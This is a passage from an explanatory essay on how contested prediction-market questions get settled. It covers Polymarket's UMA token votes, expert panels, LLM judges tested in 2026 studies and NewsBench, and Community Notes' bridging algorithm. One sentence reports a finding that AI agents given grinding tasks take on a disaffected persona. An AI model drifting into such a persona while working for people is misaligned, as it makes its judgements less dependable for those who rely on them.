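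Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that nothing prevents token holders from betting on a contract and then voting on its outcome. Chepkova summarises the newspaper's findings from public blockchain records. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold the tokens) had more than half of the voting power.

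Barron's found conflicts of interest much more often. In 36 of 50 randomly chosen votes from a four-month period, some voters had active bets on the contract in question, and all of them voted for the side they had bet on. Conflicts of interest are common by either newspaper's count, and the counts may differ because the newspapers covered different periods or linked wallets to betting accounts differently.

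The perfect match between bets and votes does not prove that the bets caused the votes, because a person who sincerely believes the answer is yes will buy yes and vote yes. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to find voters whose bets went against the evidence and check how they voted.

Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If he is right, the bettors' own votes did not decide any of the cases, but the bettors could still have influenced other voters, as the 10% holder in the Trump–Xi dispute apparently did. Polymarket replied that the penalty gives voters a strong reason to respect a verifiable outcome whatever they have bet. That is hard to accept if the penalty is still 0.1%. The holder in the table would lose 12.5 tokens, or about $6, by voting against the winning side. With $10,000 at stake on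 the other answer, voting for it would be worthwhile if the vote had even a one in 1,500 chance of changing the result.

A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the UMA.rocks group had removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted that he regularly voted on contracts he had bet on. He defended this more bluntly, telling the Wall Street Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about effort, since reading the rules and evidence in a complicated case can take hours, and Liu and colleagues note that UMA's penalty does not rise with the work involved. People with money on the contract may be among the few who bother. But their knowledge does not make them impartial, and UMA counts votes by token, with no adjustment for political or any other balance.

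### Ukraine's minerals, March 2025

Early in 2025, the United States was pressing Ukraine to sign an agreement on its mineral resources. A Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading volume let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to such a deal before April. Someone proposed settling the contract as yes when no qualifying agreement existed. Someone else challenged the proposal, and the token holders voted to settle the contract as yes.

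Liu and colleagues use this as their main example of a failed settlement. The wording was clear enough, and anyone could check that there was no agreement yet, so the dispute was about who had the authority to decide the outcome. Once UMA's voters had chosen an answer, losing traders could not use the public evidence to appeal, because UMA's rules define the correct outcome as whichever answer wins the vote.

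The paper proposes a second stage in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond and send the case to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the stake of those who voted wrongly and use it to compensate traders. Before each vote, the system would check that voters had more to lose from a false verdict than they could gain. In a simulation with Polymarket's past contracts, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were at most about $120 for 99% of the contracts the system accepted.

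Such a reviewer could easily have corrected the minerals verdict. It would help less in a case like Venezuela's election, where people disagree about which authority to trust, because the reviewer would be one more authority. The proposal also weakens the original case for a vote, since anyone who wanted to capture the system could focus on the reviewer.

### Zelenskyy's suit, July 2025

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion. Polymarket offered a contract on whether he would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit in The Hague. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit, but traders who had bet on no insisted it wasn't. The token holders settled the contract as no in July. Its trading volume was $237 million, according to The Defiant's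 *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*.

Everyone had seen the photographs, and more evidence about the jacket would not have settled the dispute. The voters had to decide what "suit" meant, and whether the news organisations' use of the word satisfied a rule that relied on credible reporting. Voting is a reasonable way to choose a definition, since an ordinary word's meaning depends on how people use it. But these voters chose the definition after the bets were in, and they were at most a few hundred cryptocurrency holders, not a sample of English speakers. Defining a suit in the rules, for example as a matching jacket and trousers, would probably have prevented the dispute.

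### The "permanent peace deal", June 2026

On 14 June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an agreement to end their war. Polymarket had taken bets on whether they would reach a "permanent peace deal" by several deadlines, and the contract for 15 June alone had attracted more than $120 million. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), an agreement counted only if it explicitly indicated that military hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signaled a lasting end to them. A temporary ceasefire did not count.

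Traders who had bet on yes pointed out that both governments had confirmed a deal before the deadline. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had also described it as an immediate and permanent end to military operations, according to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*. Traders on the other side replied that nobody had signed a final document. The agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, and Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions were still under negotiation. On 17 June, while the vote was still open, Trump called the agreement a memorandum of understanding and said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

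More than 99% of the voting power went to yes in the vote on Polymarket's US-Iran peace-deal contract. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) reports that the contract closed as yes and puts the total bets on the peace-deal contracts at almost $480 million. The losers complained that the formal signing came only on 17 June, after the deadline. One of them calculated that seven of the 565 voters controlled more than half of the votes. An analysis also identified at least three wallets that had bet on yes and voted for it. The losers said that Polymarket had not answered their appeals and that they planned to go to court.

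The traders knew roughly what the two governments had announced. They mostly disagreed about whether a promise to stop fighting for good counts as "permanent" while the terms of the peace are still open. The verdict is defensible because two countries can end a war before they agree on sanctions, and Trump's threat came after the deadline. But the rule required an explicit or clear signal of a lasting peace, and a memorandum that started 60 days of talks is a weak one. The losers also plan to seek a court review, which adds a dispute about who has the authority to decide.

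If the seven large holders had a little over half of the votes and 99% of all votes went to yes, then about 98% of the other votes did too, so the large holders did not outvote a reluctant majority. This does not show that the other voters were convinced, because the payoff table predicts a landslide whenever voters can tell which side will win, even if they have read only the Discord channel and not the agreement. Trading also stayed open throughout (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*), so the price during those days was largely a forecast of the vote. Any answer key built from Polymarket's records will list a permanent peace by 15 June 2026, even if the two countries go back to war.

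## Letting experts or AI judges decide

Anyone who stakes UMA tokens can vote on whether a memorandum amounts to a permanent peace, even if they know little about diplomacy. Experts in the subject could decide instead, but they are slow, and there are too few of them to answer all the questions. Several groups have therefore tried AI judges, which are language models that settle a question or grade an answer in an expert's place.

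### The argument for experts

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, argues for expert judges in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. He advises the company, which evaluates how chatbots handle news and politics. He thinks grading a chatbot by whether it takes the side you like "confuses partisanship for truth". He says a good answer reports what is known, admits what is uncertain and gives each side's best case. It should also be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming, he says, "rather than hiding behind false balance".

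Grading answers by this standard takes knowledge that most people lack. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives the example of civilian casualty figures in an ongoing war. An evaluator has to notice whether an answer separates verified numbers from provisional reports and from claims by interested parties. Ordinary raters can tell whether an answer is coherent, but few can check this. Automated tests with fixed answers work well for dates and names but poorly for such judgements. AI companies could hire specialists, but they would still be choosing the tests for their own products, and even well-meaning staff would feel pressure to choose flattering ones.

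Experts have political opinions. Forum AI does not require its experts to be neutral, only to be able to set out opposing arguments fairly. It relies on their reputations to keep them honest. They work under their own names and have spent decades building their standing, so a dishonest verdict could hurt them more than the small penalty an anonymous UMA voter risks. The company also wants a mix of professions, since a former official may read diplomatic signals well while an investigative reporter is better at spotting a planted story. It tries to include both parties but warns that insisting on a perfectly balanced "nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers.

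This argument is strongest for questions that factual knowledge can help answer. In Venezuela, someone who knew how the voting machines print results at each polling station could weigh the opposition's tally sheets better than someone who had only heard both sides' claims. Expertise helps less with value judgements, such as whether an election's faults make it unfair. Forum AI's boldest claim is that its experts reason better than current AI systems about complex political issues. The essay supports this by describing what experts know, such as which sources to trust in a given context, but it offers no test of the claim.

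### How NewsBench grades chatbots

Because experts cannot grade millions of answers, Forum AI trains AI judges to imitate them. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the procedure. Staff collect political questions like those people ask chatbots. In long interviews, experts explain how they would analyze an answer, and staff turn these explanations into written criteria. The experts then apply the criteria to real chatbot answers. When they disagree in good faith, staff revise the criteria and repeat the exercise until the verdicts are consistent. The company then gives the AI judges the experts' verdicts and reasoning, and adjusts the judges until their verdicts closely match the experts'. The hardest cases go to a panel of experts and to the company's leadership.

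Revising criteria until experts agree makes the grading more consistent, but it may remove the points on which informed people disagree. Hall concedes that the AI judges capture only "the central tendency of expert judgment". That is a sensible target when experts differ slightly about how well an answer handles its sources. But if a panel splits about evenly over whether an election was stolen, the central tendency is either the view of a narrow majority or a compromise that nobody on the panel believes.

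In May 2026, Forum AI released its first results from NewsBench, a test built this way. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the company put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and had AI judges grade the 12,542 answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources. The judges had reached 86% agreement with the consensus of a bipartisan group of experts. The judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers, and almost a quarter failed on neutrality.

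| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Paired voter-ID prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 9% | left about 16 times as often as right | failed both |
| Gemini | 25% | left about 5 times as often as right | passed both |
| Claude | 41% | left about 13 times as often as right | passed both |
| Grok | 43% | right about 4 times as often as left | failed both |

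Forum AI reported that 90% of answers about the coming midterm elections were materially flawed. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. More than half of all election answers therefore failed only because of a perceived lean or a poor source.

Readers can check many of the factual errors. Gemini, for instance, reported that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Neutrality is harder to check. The voter-ID test used two prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini discussed each claim without endorsing it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received, an inconsistency anyone can see by comparing its two answers. Grok consistently took the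 right-wing position, so failing it requires a further judgement that a neutral chatbot should not take a side on voter ID.

Many people would accept that judgement about voter ID, since the dispute is partly about what democracy requires. A question about political corruption is harder to grade. ChatGPT declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a shortlist that named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case". Forum AI counts this as a neutrality failure. But under Hall's standard, a chatbot should be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming, so the grade depends partly on whether the evidence about Trump is overwhelming. People who disagree about that will disagree about the grade, whatever the written criteria are.

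The 86% figure is also less informative than it looks. If about three quarters of answers pass on neutrality, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts about 75% of the time. The AI judges probably disagreed with the experts less often on accuracy than on neutrality or sources. If they had misjudged a random 14% of answers on accuracy, even a chatbot that never erred would have appeared to be wrong 14% of the time, but ChatGPT's measured rate was only 9%. Forum AI's announcement does not break down the disagreements by subject or political direction. That breakdown matters because a judge that tended to overlook one side's slant would distort the ratios in the table even if it matched the experts on most answers.

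Forum AI has a commercial interest in this work. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that the company, co-founded by Brown, a former head of news at Meta, sells evaluations for a monthly fee and supplies data for training AI models. Its first $3 million in funding included money from the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company whose product was not among the four that NewsBench tested. Forum AI pays some of its experts, and others own shares. HumanX's conference biography, *Campbell Brown*, lists AI labs and government contractors among those the company helps. The founders also write that Forum AI's experts create original content to fill gaps the company finds across several AI systems.

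An AI company could therefore pay for a test, buy material that addresses the weaknesses it revealed, and then score better on the next test. The chatbot might have improved, or only learned what these judges like. There is no evidence that Forum AI has favoured a customer. But Forum AI itself argued against AI companies grading themselves on the grounds that a conflict of interest can matter even when nobody acts in bad faith, and the same applies to an evaluator that sells to the companies it grades.

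### How often fact-checkers agree

Forum AI's staff worked with its experts until the experts' verdicts were consistent. Professional fact-checkers, the journalists who rate the accuracy of politicians' statements, show how often specialists agree without such preparation.

Political scientists have criticized fact-checkers' methods. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) objected that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it were a single fact, and classify predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have occurred. It argued that these practices treat facts as unambiguous, leaving no room for genuine political debate about them. Michelle Amazeen's reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, found a high level of consistency among fact-checkers, which suggested that they were doing more than expressing opinions.

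Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found much less consistency when she compared two leading American outlets, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. They had both checked only about one statement in ten. The abstract of her draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the statements they shared. This statistic measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

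$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. According to the overview article *Fact checking*, the two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of 77 shared statements and a close one to another 22. Identical ratings on 64% of statements would give a kappa of 0.52 if chance alone produced them about 24% of the time. Lim considered this level of agreement too low for social science.

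The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so ratings of "mostly false" and "false" counted as agreement (Poynter, 2017). PolitiFact's editor objected to how Lim had matched the outlets' different rating scales. The published version of Lim's study, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), found fairly good agreement on clear cases and much lower agreement on ambiguous ones. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two outlets on Trump's false and misleading statements during his first presidency. The outlets almost always agreed on whether a statement was deceptive, but only moderately on how deceptive it was.

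These results are fairly encouraging for yes-or-no forecasting questions, which need only a final verdict, but less so for grading neutrality, which is a matter of degree. They are also less encouraging for contested outcomes, which resemble Lim's ambiguous cases more than her clear ones. Fact-checkers also choose which statements to check, and two outlets that rarely choose the same one may overlap mainly on conspicuous statements.

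Fact-checkers might also agree because they share political biases, as Uscinski (2015) argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replying to Amazeen, who had treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that they do share biases. Two outlets would agree often whether both were honest or both had the same slant. Distinguishing these cases would require judges from different political camps, or statements whose truth later became clear to everyone.

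### Three tests of AI judges on forecasting questions

AI judges seem better suited to resolving forecasting questions than to judging neutrality, because they only have to find out whether something happened. Three studies published in 2026 measured how well language models do this.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch used AI systems to write the questions as well as settle them. Web-searching language models turned news articles and company analyses into 14,073 draft questions. Other models then filtered out drafts they rated as trivial, ambiguous or hard for an AI judge to settle. This left 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three copies of a judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. The copies disagreed on 131 questions,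 which went to a judge built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four mistakes. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimated that the AI judges were right about 95% of the time. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, so one person would have needed about 325 hours for the full set. Given that workload, a 5% error rate seems acceptable for most purposes.

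The results on annulment are less reassuring. The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions, and the researchers used this to estimate a rate of about 4% for the whole set, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. They took the lower rate as a sign that their questions were at least as good as human-written ones. But the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be chance, and FutureSearch had discarded almost nine in ten of its drafts. At a rate of 4%, about 60 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, but the AI judges annulled five. The Gemini judges alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Contested outcomes sometimes have no answer, so a judge that almost always finds one is a poor choice for grading them.

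Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five language models with web access on harder questions, using 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since been settled. Each model decided every contract three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official settlement on 232 contracts, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were close behind, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, agreed on 71.43%.

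These numbers probably overstate how well the models can replace a vote. The researchers instructed the models to use only information from before the official decision, but a prompt cannot stop a search engine from returning a later article about how Polymarket settled the contract. The sample also includes every settled contract with at least one dispute. Many of these contracts may never have gone to a vote, and where the dispute was over a premature proposal, the outcome would be especially easy for a model to reproduce.

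A second experiment tested whether models could predict which contracts would be disputed. The researchers gave four models the rules and timestamps of 549 disputed contracts and 549 undisputed ones. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude, was right 57% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o, 40%. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation, and that the clarity of the wording matters little. The Venezuelan case fits their point about events, but their conclusion about wording does not quite follow, because a vague rule causes no dispute if events happen to fall clearly on one side of it. Still, the models' poor results suggest that screening the wording beforehand is not a reliable way to pick out the contested questions for human judges.

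*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) examined whether several models judge better together than alone. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answered 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, all using the same retrieved articles. Each model alone was right 81% to 82% of the time. Combining their answers in a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence raised accuracy only slightly, to 83.43%.

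Voting helped so little because the models made the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and err independently, the majority should be right with probability

$$0.82^3 + 3 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.91.$$

But when the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Meta model was also wrong 77% of the time. Kalshi's answer was yes on one question, about whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three models saw estimates that added up to about $825 billion, but they answered no because none of the articles confirmed that the bill had become law.

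Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider. Accuracy was about 76%. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the study's counts do not support that explanation. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers out of more than 3,500, so accuracy must have been close to 76% before the debate began. Something else about that run probably explains the figure, and the counts show only that debate did not help.

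When the models were unanimous and reported high confidence, as they did on 47% of questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. When they split two to one, they were right only 58% of the time. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people, which would save a lot of work on routine questions. Unanimity alone is a weaker safeguard, since the models were unanimously wrong on 114 questions and wrong after a split vote on only 89.

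### What the accuracy figures leave out

In the second and third studies, "accuracy" means agreement with a market's official answer. A model that correctly said Ukraine and the United States had no minerals agreement in March 2025 would be marked wrong for disagreeing with UMA. A model judging the Venezuelan election could not have matched both Metaculus and Polymarket, because they recorded different winners.

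If an AI judge agrees with the official judge on a share *s* of yes-or-no questions, their accuracy rates can differ by at most 1 − *s*. If the official judge is right 99% of the time, an AI judge that agrees with it on 90% of questions must be right on at least 89%. But if the official judge is right on only half of the contested questions, an AI judge that agrees with it on 90% of them is right on between 40% and 60%. Training the AI judge to imitate the official judge more closely would only bring its accuracy closer to 50%.

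The expert in the FutureSearch study provided a more independent check by working out the answers afresh. But the sample was random, and only 1.9% of the questions in the full set were about elections and vote outcomes. A sample of 100 would contain about two of them, and perhaps neither would be contested. An AI judge could therefore get every disputed election wrong and still score about 95% overall.

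The overall averages in the other studies also don't show how well the models did on political questions. Wen and colleagues give no separate figure for political disputes, but politics accounted for about a fifth of the disputed contracts they collected. If the same was true of the 259 they tested, about 53 were political. DeepSeek disagreed with the official answer on 27 contracts, so its agreement on political disputes could be anywhere from about 50%, if all 27 were political, to 100%, if none were. Kota does report results by subject. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 91.3% of election questions, but on only 79.4% of other political questions, where the models also split almost twice as often as on sports. Kota cites an earlier test by the blockchain company Chainlink with a similar pattern, 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics.

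Much of this gap may come from poor research, and better models should narrow it. The Gemini judges failed on a question about American sanctions on Venezuela partly because they did not properly search the database that contained the answer. The models in all three studies are now well behind the best available, so their error rates probably overstate how often current models would get clear questions wrong. For the Venezuelan contract, though, a capable model could have worked out who had won but would still have needed an instruction about whether to report that winner or the officially declared one.

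### Whether AI judges lean towards a party

UMA's voters can have money on the contract they are judging. An AI judge avoids that problem, but it may have a political lean. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that AI judges have hidden and unpredictable measurement biases that the usual prompting techniques do not remove. These biases are not necessarily partisan. On political bias, Hall writes in his account of Forum AI's method that existing AI judges come with "little published evidence of validity".

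The NewsBench results give some reason for concern, since three of the four chatbots leaned left and the fourth leaned right. But the results concern chatbots' answers to users, and a model that volunteers a left-wing explanation of inequality might still report accurately whether a bill passed. The lean is more likely to matter when the evidence is mixed or the criteria contain a word such as "fair". Hall also mentions his finding that AI agents' biases change with the work they do, and that agents given grinding, thankless tasks tend to adopt a disaffected persona. Grading thousands of answers could be such a task.

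Overall accuracy cannot reveal a partisan lean. A judge that makes ten mistakes on 100 disputed political questions is 90% accurate whether the mistakes favour each of two parties five times or the same party ten times. Evenly split mistakes mostly add noise to forecasters' scores, but one-sided mistakes reward forecasters who expect the favoured party to do well. The forecasting studies by Bosse, Wen and Kota report accuracy or agreement without sorting the errors by which party they helped.

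An evaluator could do that by recording, before the AI judge sees a question, which party would welcome each answer, and then comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Correct answers are easy to get for most questions, but for the contested ones, where a lean would matter most, the evaluator would first have to decide who was right. Adding more AI judges would not solve this, because if most of them lean the same way, a majority vote preserves the lean, just as Kota's vote preserved the mistakes the models shared.

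## Requiring agreement across political camps

An evaluator who cannot find a neutral judge can ask judges from opposing camps and accept only the answers they share, an approach researchers call bridging. Polymarket used a simple form of it for the 2024 US presidential election when it promised to settle once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all named the same winner. Fox's audience leans right and NBC's leans left, so supporters of the losing candidate would have found it hard to dismiss the result as partisan. Lake (2024) reports in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* that if the three had not agreed, the contract would have stayed open until the inauguration and paid out on whoever took office.

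A shared verdict is also more likely to be true if each camp errs only in its own favour. Suppose Fox's only mistakes were calling races wrongly for Republicans, and NBC's were calling them wrongly for Democrats. Any call they shared would be right, because a wrong one would require one network to err against its own side. The evaluator would not need to know how biased either network was. This reasoning fails for errors with other causes, such as a faulty vote count that both networks relied on.

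All three called the race for Trump, and Polymarket paid out the day after the election without needing the fallback. In a disputed election, the fallback could determine the payout. Government and opposition media in Venezuela would hardly have named the same winner in July 2024, so if Polymarket had used such a rule there, the contract would have waited until January 2025 and paid out on Maduro's inauguration, whoever had won the votes. His supporters would have had no reason to concede earlier, since waiting would give them the result they wanted.

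### How Community Notes finds agreement

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The program, now called Community Notes, began in 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot limited to some users in the United States. During the pilot, a note reached Helpful status if at least 84% of its ratings were Helpful, so a camp that supplied most of a note's raters could get it approved. In February 2022 the company switched to a bridging algorithm. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by people who worked on the algorithm at Twitter, describes how it works.

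The algorithm converts ratings to numbers (1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful, 0 for Not Helpful) and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis. The product of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its helpfulness term was at least 0.40, labelled it Not Helpful at −0.08 or below, and left it undecided in between.

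The program learns people's positions from their ratings, without being told their politics, by placing people who rate alike close together. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, estimated people's politics from which members of parliament they follow, and found that the resulting axis still matched the main political divide in all 13 countries studied. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and almost 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

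A simplified example shows how a popular note can lose. Suppose the general average is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater's position is either −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share Helpful | Helpfulness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Note B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.50 |

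Both notes would have passed the 84% rule, and A has twice as many Helpful ratings as B. Fitting A's ratings requires 0.4 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 for the left and 0.4 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0 for the right. This gives A a helpfulness of 0.10 and a position of −0.5, so it stays hidden. Both camps give B an average rating of 0.9, so it has a helpfulness of 0.50 and a position of zero, and X shows it.

If the four right-wing raters had ignored Note A, only the first equation would remain, and many pairs of numbers would satisfy it, including a helpfulness of 0.6 with a position of zero. The program selects the pair with the smallest penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of the helpfulness term plus 0.03 times the square of the position. Because helpfulness is penalized five times as heavily, the solution is again 0.10 and −0.5. A note with unanimous support from one side therefore scores no higher on helpfulness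 when the other side stays silent than when it objects.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X still uses this formula with a single axis. X has added separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, and a requirement that a note's position be within 0.5 of zero.

### Bridging compared with a majority vote

Before adopting the algorithm, Twitter tested it in December 2021 by showing misleading posts to 7,387 users, some with a note and some without. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

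The 41% is probably too high, because Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly luck. In a new survey the following April, notes chosen by the winning algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%. That survey used a lower threshold for including notes, which may explain part of the difference. It did not test the 84% rule again, so it cannot show how much of the original advantage was real.

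*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the switch to the bridging algorithm. Ratings split less cleanly into two opposing groups after the switch, although negative ratings became more common. Ten independent evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored 28.8 on average, against 15.5 for the earlier ones, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. The bridging algorithm also produced a verdict on fewer notes than a majority rule would have. There is therefore better evidence that it makes verdicts more acceptable to both camps than that it makes them more accurate.

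### Politically balanced crowds

An evaluator can also recruit equal numbers of people from each camp and average their answers. This differs from a UMA vote, where large token holders dominate whatever their politics, and from Community Notes, where raters choose what to rate. Averaging always produces an answer, even if the camps disagree completely.

Small, politically balanced crowds do surprisingly well against professionals. Allen and colleagues found in 2021 that these crowds' ratings of a headline's accuracy predicted whether most fact-checkers would call it true. Pennycook and Rand found in 2019 that Americans on both sides of politics largely agree about which news sources are good. Wojcik and colleagues review other research, with mixed results. In one study, even well-informed crowds with algorithmic help did worse than fact-checkers. In another, a large enough panel of informed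 people outperformed three expert journalists. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which crowds' credibility ratings tracked those of journalism experts more closely than those of scientists.

These studies suggest that a forecasting platform could replace a fact-checker with a balanced panel on ordinary political questions without losing much accuracy. They are weaker evidence about contested outcomes because they measure accuracy against fact-checkers' verdicts, and fact-checkers agree much less on ambiguous statements than on clear ones. Averaging also hides the disagreement that bridging is meant to detect. If everyone on the left gives a 90% chance that an election was fair and everyone on the right gives 10%, the balanced average is 50%, the same as if everyone were unsure.

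A verdict may persuade people without support from both camps. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, showed 216 Americans false headlines with corrections labelled as coming from a left-leaning or right-leaning fact-checker. The corrections reduced belief in the headlines even when they came from the opposing camp. But the researchers used only headlines that both a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning or centrist one had already debunked, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept an opponent's verdict when their own side's experts reject it.

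### How often political notes appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined every Community Note up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, and found that 85% remained undecided, about 12% were rated Helpful, and 3% were rated Not Helpful. In all four elections they examined, notes about the election did worse than other notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
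|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The pattern continued into 2026. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.3 million notes and found that X had shown 10.85% of them. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza.

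These figures do not show that partisans blocked nine out of ten true statements about elections, because many hidden notes are presumably bad and others get too few ratings. But political posts attract more than their share of ratings, so a lack of ratings is unlikely to explain why political notes do worse. An answer key built this way would contain many claims about scams and few about elections, even though people can usually recognise a scam without agreement from both parties.

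The designer of a bridging system also has to choose which division to bridge. When Andreou and Sirivianos let the program learn two axes, the first roughly separated left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the hidden notes may have been less helpful, since their helpfulness terms were low whether the program used one axis or two. But for a question about an election result, people's trust in the electoral authority could matter as much as their party, and a panel with equal numbers from each party might consist entirely of people who trust that authority.

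### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, while only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a 2025 proposal, had recommended this arrangement. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of Helpful notes per day has since grown by 86%. Their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026.

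Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer over three months, comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes on average. In the model with separate groups of raters, the estimated advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The smaller number matters more because a bridging rule requires support from both sides. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes reached Helpful status, a difference that could be due to chance.

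AI can therefore supply more notes for people to agree on, but it may not help much where they disagree. X's rules also give developers a reason to avoid contested topics. An AI writer may post 50 notes a day if 10% of its notes succeed, after subtracting those rated Not Helpful, and 500 a day if 20% do. At the rates above, a developer has a better chance of earning the larger quota by writing about scams than about elections.

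### Blocking a true statement

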